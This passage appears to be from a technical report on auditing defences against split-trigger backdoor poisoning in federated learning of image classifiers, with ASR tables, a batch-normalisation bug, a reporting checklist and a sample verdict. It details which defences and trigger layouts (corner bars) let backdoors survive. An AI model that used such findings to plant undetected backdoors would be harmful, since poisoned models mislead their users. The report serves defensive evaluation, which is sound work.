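| Clothing | FLTrust | 2.70 | 2.48 | 20.4 | 21.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 87.0 | 86.4 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | 9.39 | 3.04 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clipping with noise | 71.5 | 60.7 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | FLAME | 27.7 | 8.78 | 21.8 | 16.6 |
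| CIFAR-10 | FLTrust | 20.6 | 6.62 | 63.5 | 58.2 |

Lian and colleagues trained clean models but don't report the models' ASRs, so an auditor has to estimate the background rates for Claim 1. A rough estimate assumes that a model's ordinary mistakes are spread equally over the nine wrong classes. Under Multi-Krum, clean accuracy was 99.0 per cent on digits, 88.4 on clothing and 84.5 on CIFAR-10, which gives background rates of about 0.1, 1.3 and 1.7 per cent. The true rates could be two or three times higher if more mistakes fall on the target class than on the others.

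On digits and clothing, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust gave results compatible with these estimates. The "whole" column is the better evidence, because the split attack often failed on these small networks even without a defence. The "pieces" column can be misleading. For example, clipping with noise seems to have stopped the split attack on clothing, with an ASR of 2.24 per cent, but it left the ASR at 66.2 per cent when the four clients trained on the whole trigger.

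CIFAR-10 is the harder test, since both attacks worked well there without a defence. Multi-Krum's ASR of 3.04 per cent for the split trigger may be the background rate or a weak backdoor. FLAME's 8.78 per cent and FLTrust's 6.62 per cent are probably too high to be background. Under each of these defences, the ASR was higher when the clients trained on the whole trigger, so splitting it didn't help the backdoor get past them.

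Multi-Krum also discarded many honest updates, which the table doesn't show. The server kept eight of the ten updates in every round, so it discarded 400 over the attack window. The four attackers sent only about 80 updates in all, so at least 320 of the discarded updates came from honest clients, about a sixth of everything those clients sent. Rejecting two updates per round could usually exclude every attacker present, because more than two of the four rarely took part in the same round.

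FLAME caught 83.4 per cent of the malicious updates carrying pieces of the trigger here, but only 35.6 per cent in the CIFAR-10 benchmark by Dao and colleagues, where ten of 100 clients were malicious. The number of attackers is one likely reason for the gap, but the attack schedules and code also differed, so neither result measures FLAME's performance in general.

The published results cover these defended models only at the end of the attack window, with the whole trigger and with the bars close together. Lian and colleagues say that their released data include results for all 15 combinations, so an auditor may be able to check the pieces without training any models.

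### The error that spoiled the first runs

The CIFAR-10 rows in the table come from runs with the corrected code mentioned in the second section. The error involved batch normalisation, which many image networks use to rescale the values passing through a layer, using a stored mean and variance. Clients send these statistics to the server along with the weights. In the first version of the code, the defences treated the statistics as weights, so they included them in every distance measurement and added random noise to them.

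All 20 of the original FLAME runs on ResNet-18, including those without an attacker, broke down after six to eight rounds because the model's outputs were no longer valid numbers. A variance can't be negative, but adding noise to a small one can make it negative. When Lian and colleagues replayed a run of another network with clipping and noise, they found negative variances after 14 rounds.

They corrected the code by leaving the statistics out of the defences' calculations and averaging them over the accepted clients, then repeated 60 runs. The ASR fell under Multi-Krum and rose under FLTrust. The share of malicious updates that FLTrust admitted rose from about 26 to about 60 per cent, so the original runs had made it look far better at rejecting attackers than it was.

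An auditor can catch such errors by first running every defence without attackers and checking that clean accuracy stays normal. The results should list runs that break down separately, because a model that produces no valid output rarely produces the target either, and a poorly written script could count this as a success for the defence.

### Three repairs with 100 clean images

To test the repairs, Lian and colleagues retrained 30 undefended CIFAR-10 models and applied three methods to each: fine-pruning, fine-tuning alone, and Neural Cleanse's repair with a recovered pattern. Each method used the same 100 clean images, equal in number to 0.2 per cent of CIFAR-10's training set. One group of ResNet-18 models had the bars close together, another had one bar in each corner of the image, and a third group used a VGG-11 network with the bars close together.

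Fine-pruning and fine-tuning had almost no effect on the backdoors. They changed the average ASR by −1.4 to +5.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 to 5.8 points. Both might do better with more than 100 images. The table shows the results for Neural Cleanse, in per cent.

| Network and layout | Clients trained on | ASR before | ASR after | Best piece after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
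|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, close together | Whole trigger | 87.0 | 20.9 | 1.3 | 85.7 | 79.2 |
| ResNet-18, close together | Pieces | 86.4 | 11.7 | 4.2 | 85.9 | 78.4 |
| ResNet-18, corners | Whole trigger | 85.7 | 35.4 | 4.0 | 86.1 | 80.0 |
| ResNet-18, corners | Pieces | 92.7 | 58.4 | 11.2 | 85.8 | 80.3 |
| VGG-11, close together | Whole trigger | 81.1 | 27.7 | 5.0 | 82.4 | 72.8 |
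| VGG-11, close together | Pieces | 75.4 | 19.0 | 23.3 | 81.9 | 73.2 |

None of the 90 repaired models lost the whole trigger while keeping a piece that still worked strongly (see the second section). Neural Cleanse suppressed the pieces along with the whole trigger, and on ResNet-18 it left the pieces much weaker than the whole. A tester who measured only the whole trigger would therefore not have missed a strong piece in these experiments.

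However, fewer than 90 models could have revealed the problem. After fine-pruning or fine-tuning, the whole trigger still worked more than 80 per cent of the time on average, so those 60 repairs provide little evidence about what happens once it fails. Among models trained on pieces, Neural Cleanse brought the whole trigger's average success rate below 20 per cent in two groups of five. If all ten models fell below 20 per cent and none retained a working piece, the 95 per cent upper bound on how often a piece survives would still be 26 per cent. The VGG-11 group also shows that the whole-trigger ASR is not always an upper limit.

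The layout made a large difference to the repair. With the bars in the corners, the backdoor trained on pieces kept an ASR of 58.4 per cent, compared with 35.4 for the one trained on the whole trigger. Its ASR was higher in all five seeds, by 13.0 to 47.7 points, although the average gap before the repair was only 7.1 points. Neural Cleanse had found a pattern that worked 99 per cent of the time on every model, so the search hadn't failed. Training the model not to respond to that pattern evidently didn't stop it from responding to the attacker's. Lian and colleagues don't know why the repair works less well with the corner layout, or whether the distance between the bars matters more than their position in the image.

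Xie and colleagues had found the opposite effect of layout in undefended models, with low ASRs when the pieces were in the corners. Their attackers sent greatly enlarged updates in a few rounds, whereas Lian and colleagues' attackers sent ordinary updates over 200 rounds. Lian and colleagues didn't try the corner layout with enlarged updates, so the disagreement remains unexplained. On the small digit and clothing networks, however, they agreed with Xie and colleagues that splitting a corner trigger lowered the ASR, in their case by about 63 points. An auditor should include both layouts, because either could be the harder test.

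### What earlier papers measured, and a checklist

None of the 19 attack studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed compared a split trigger with a whole one planted by the same clients. All 15 papers from the second section, 11 on defences and four on attacks, used Xie and colleagues' method as a test. Four don't report how many clients carried out the attack, and only one states whether those clients enlarged their updates. Only one deliberately included a whole-trigger attack with the same number of attackers. Readers of the other papers often can't tell how demanding the test was. The 15 papers are a hand-picked sample, so the proportions may differ in the wider literature.

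The checklist Lian and colleagues propose for future studies follows from these omissions. The table applies it to their own published results for the four defences used during training.

| What to report | Published for the defended models? |
|---|---|
| Number of attackers and how often they took part | Yes |
| Amount of poisoning, and what the comparison holds equal | Yes |
| A whole-trigger attack by the same clients with the same layout | Yes |
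| Layout of the pieces and length of the attackers' local training | Yes, for one layout |
| ASR of single pieces and combinations | No |
| ASR after honest rounds | No |
| Clean accuracy at every reported time | Only for the whole-trigger attack, at the end of the window |
| Share of malicious updates admitted | Yes |

Claim 2 depends on the two missing items. The checklist also omits a retuning test and the clean model's attack success rate, and without that rate Claim 1 remains partly guesswork.

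### Judging each defence against the four claims

The table below gives verdicts on the defences against the split trigger, using CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, where the undefended attack was strong. The verdicts assume a background rate of about 2 per cent and a margin of 2 points. For the repairs, the evidence for Claim 2 comes only from single pieces of the trigger.

| Defence | Claim 1: known trigger | Claim 2: pieces, other targets, later rounds | Claim 3: nothing dormant | Claim 4: no other trigger |
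|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | Undecided (3.0%) | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Clipping with noise | Fails (60.7%) | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| FLAME | Probably fails (8.8%) | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| FLTrust | Probably fails (6.6%) | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Fine-pruning | Fails (85.9%) | Fails (one piece at 70.5%) | Untested | Untested |
| Fine-tuning | Fails (86.4%) | Fails (one piece at 71.7%) | Untested | Untested |
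| Neural Cleanse | Fails (11.7%; corners 58.4%) | Probably fails (one piece at 11.2% in corners) | Untested | Untested |

A trigger that still works refutes Claim 4 for any class of triggers that includes it. For the defences that fail Claim 1, "untested" therefore refers only to other triggers. Lian and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to repair models but reported no search for undisclosed triggers in defended models.

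If an auditor can run the retuning test on only one of these defences, FLTrust is a sensible choice. It admitted about 47 malicious updates per run on CIFAR-10 but still ended with a fairly low ASR, so its model could have learned a backdoor that the ASR mostly doesn't show. Testing Multi-Krum on digits is less urgent, because it admitted fewer than one malicious update per run on average.

An auditor could sign the following verdict:

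The audit found partial removal, and the evidence does not establish full removal for any of the seven defences. The tests used a four-bar patch planted by four of 100 clients, with five seeds per configuration. On digits and clothing, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust held the attack success rate (ASR) below 3 per cent, which is compatible with the estimated background rate. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum reduced the split trigger's ASR to 3.0 per cent, but without the clean model's ASR we cannot tell whether a weak backdoor remains. FLAME and FLTrust probably left a weak backdoor, while clipping with noise, fine-pruning and fine-tuning left a strong one. Neural Cleanse weakened the backdoor but left an ASR of 58.4 per cent when the pieces were in the corners. In no repaired model did a single piece still work strongly after the whole trigger had stopped working. We have seen no results for single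 pieces under the four defences used during training, and no tests for dormant backdoors or undisclosed triggers. These findings do not extend to natural-object triggers, text or larger groups of attackers.
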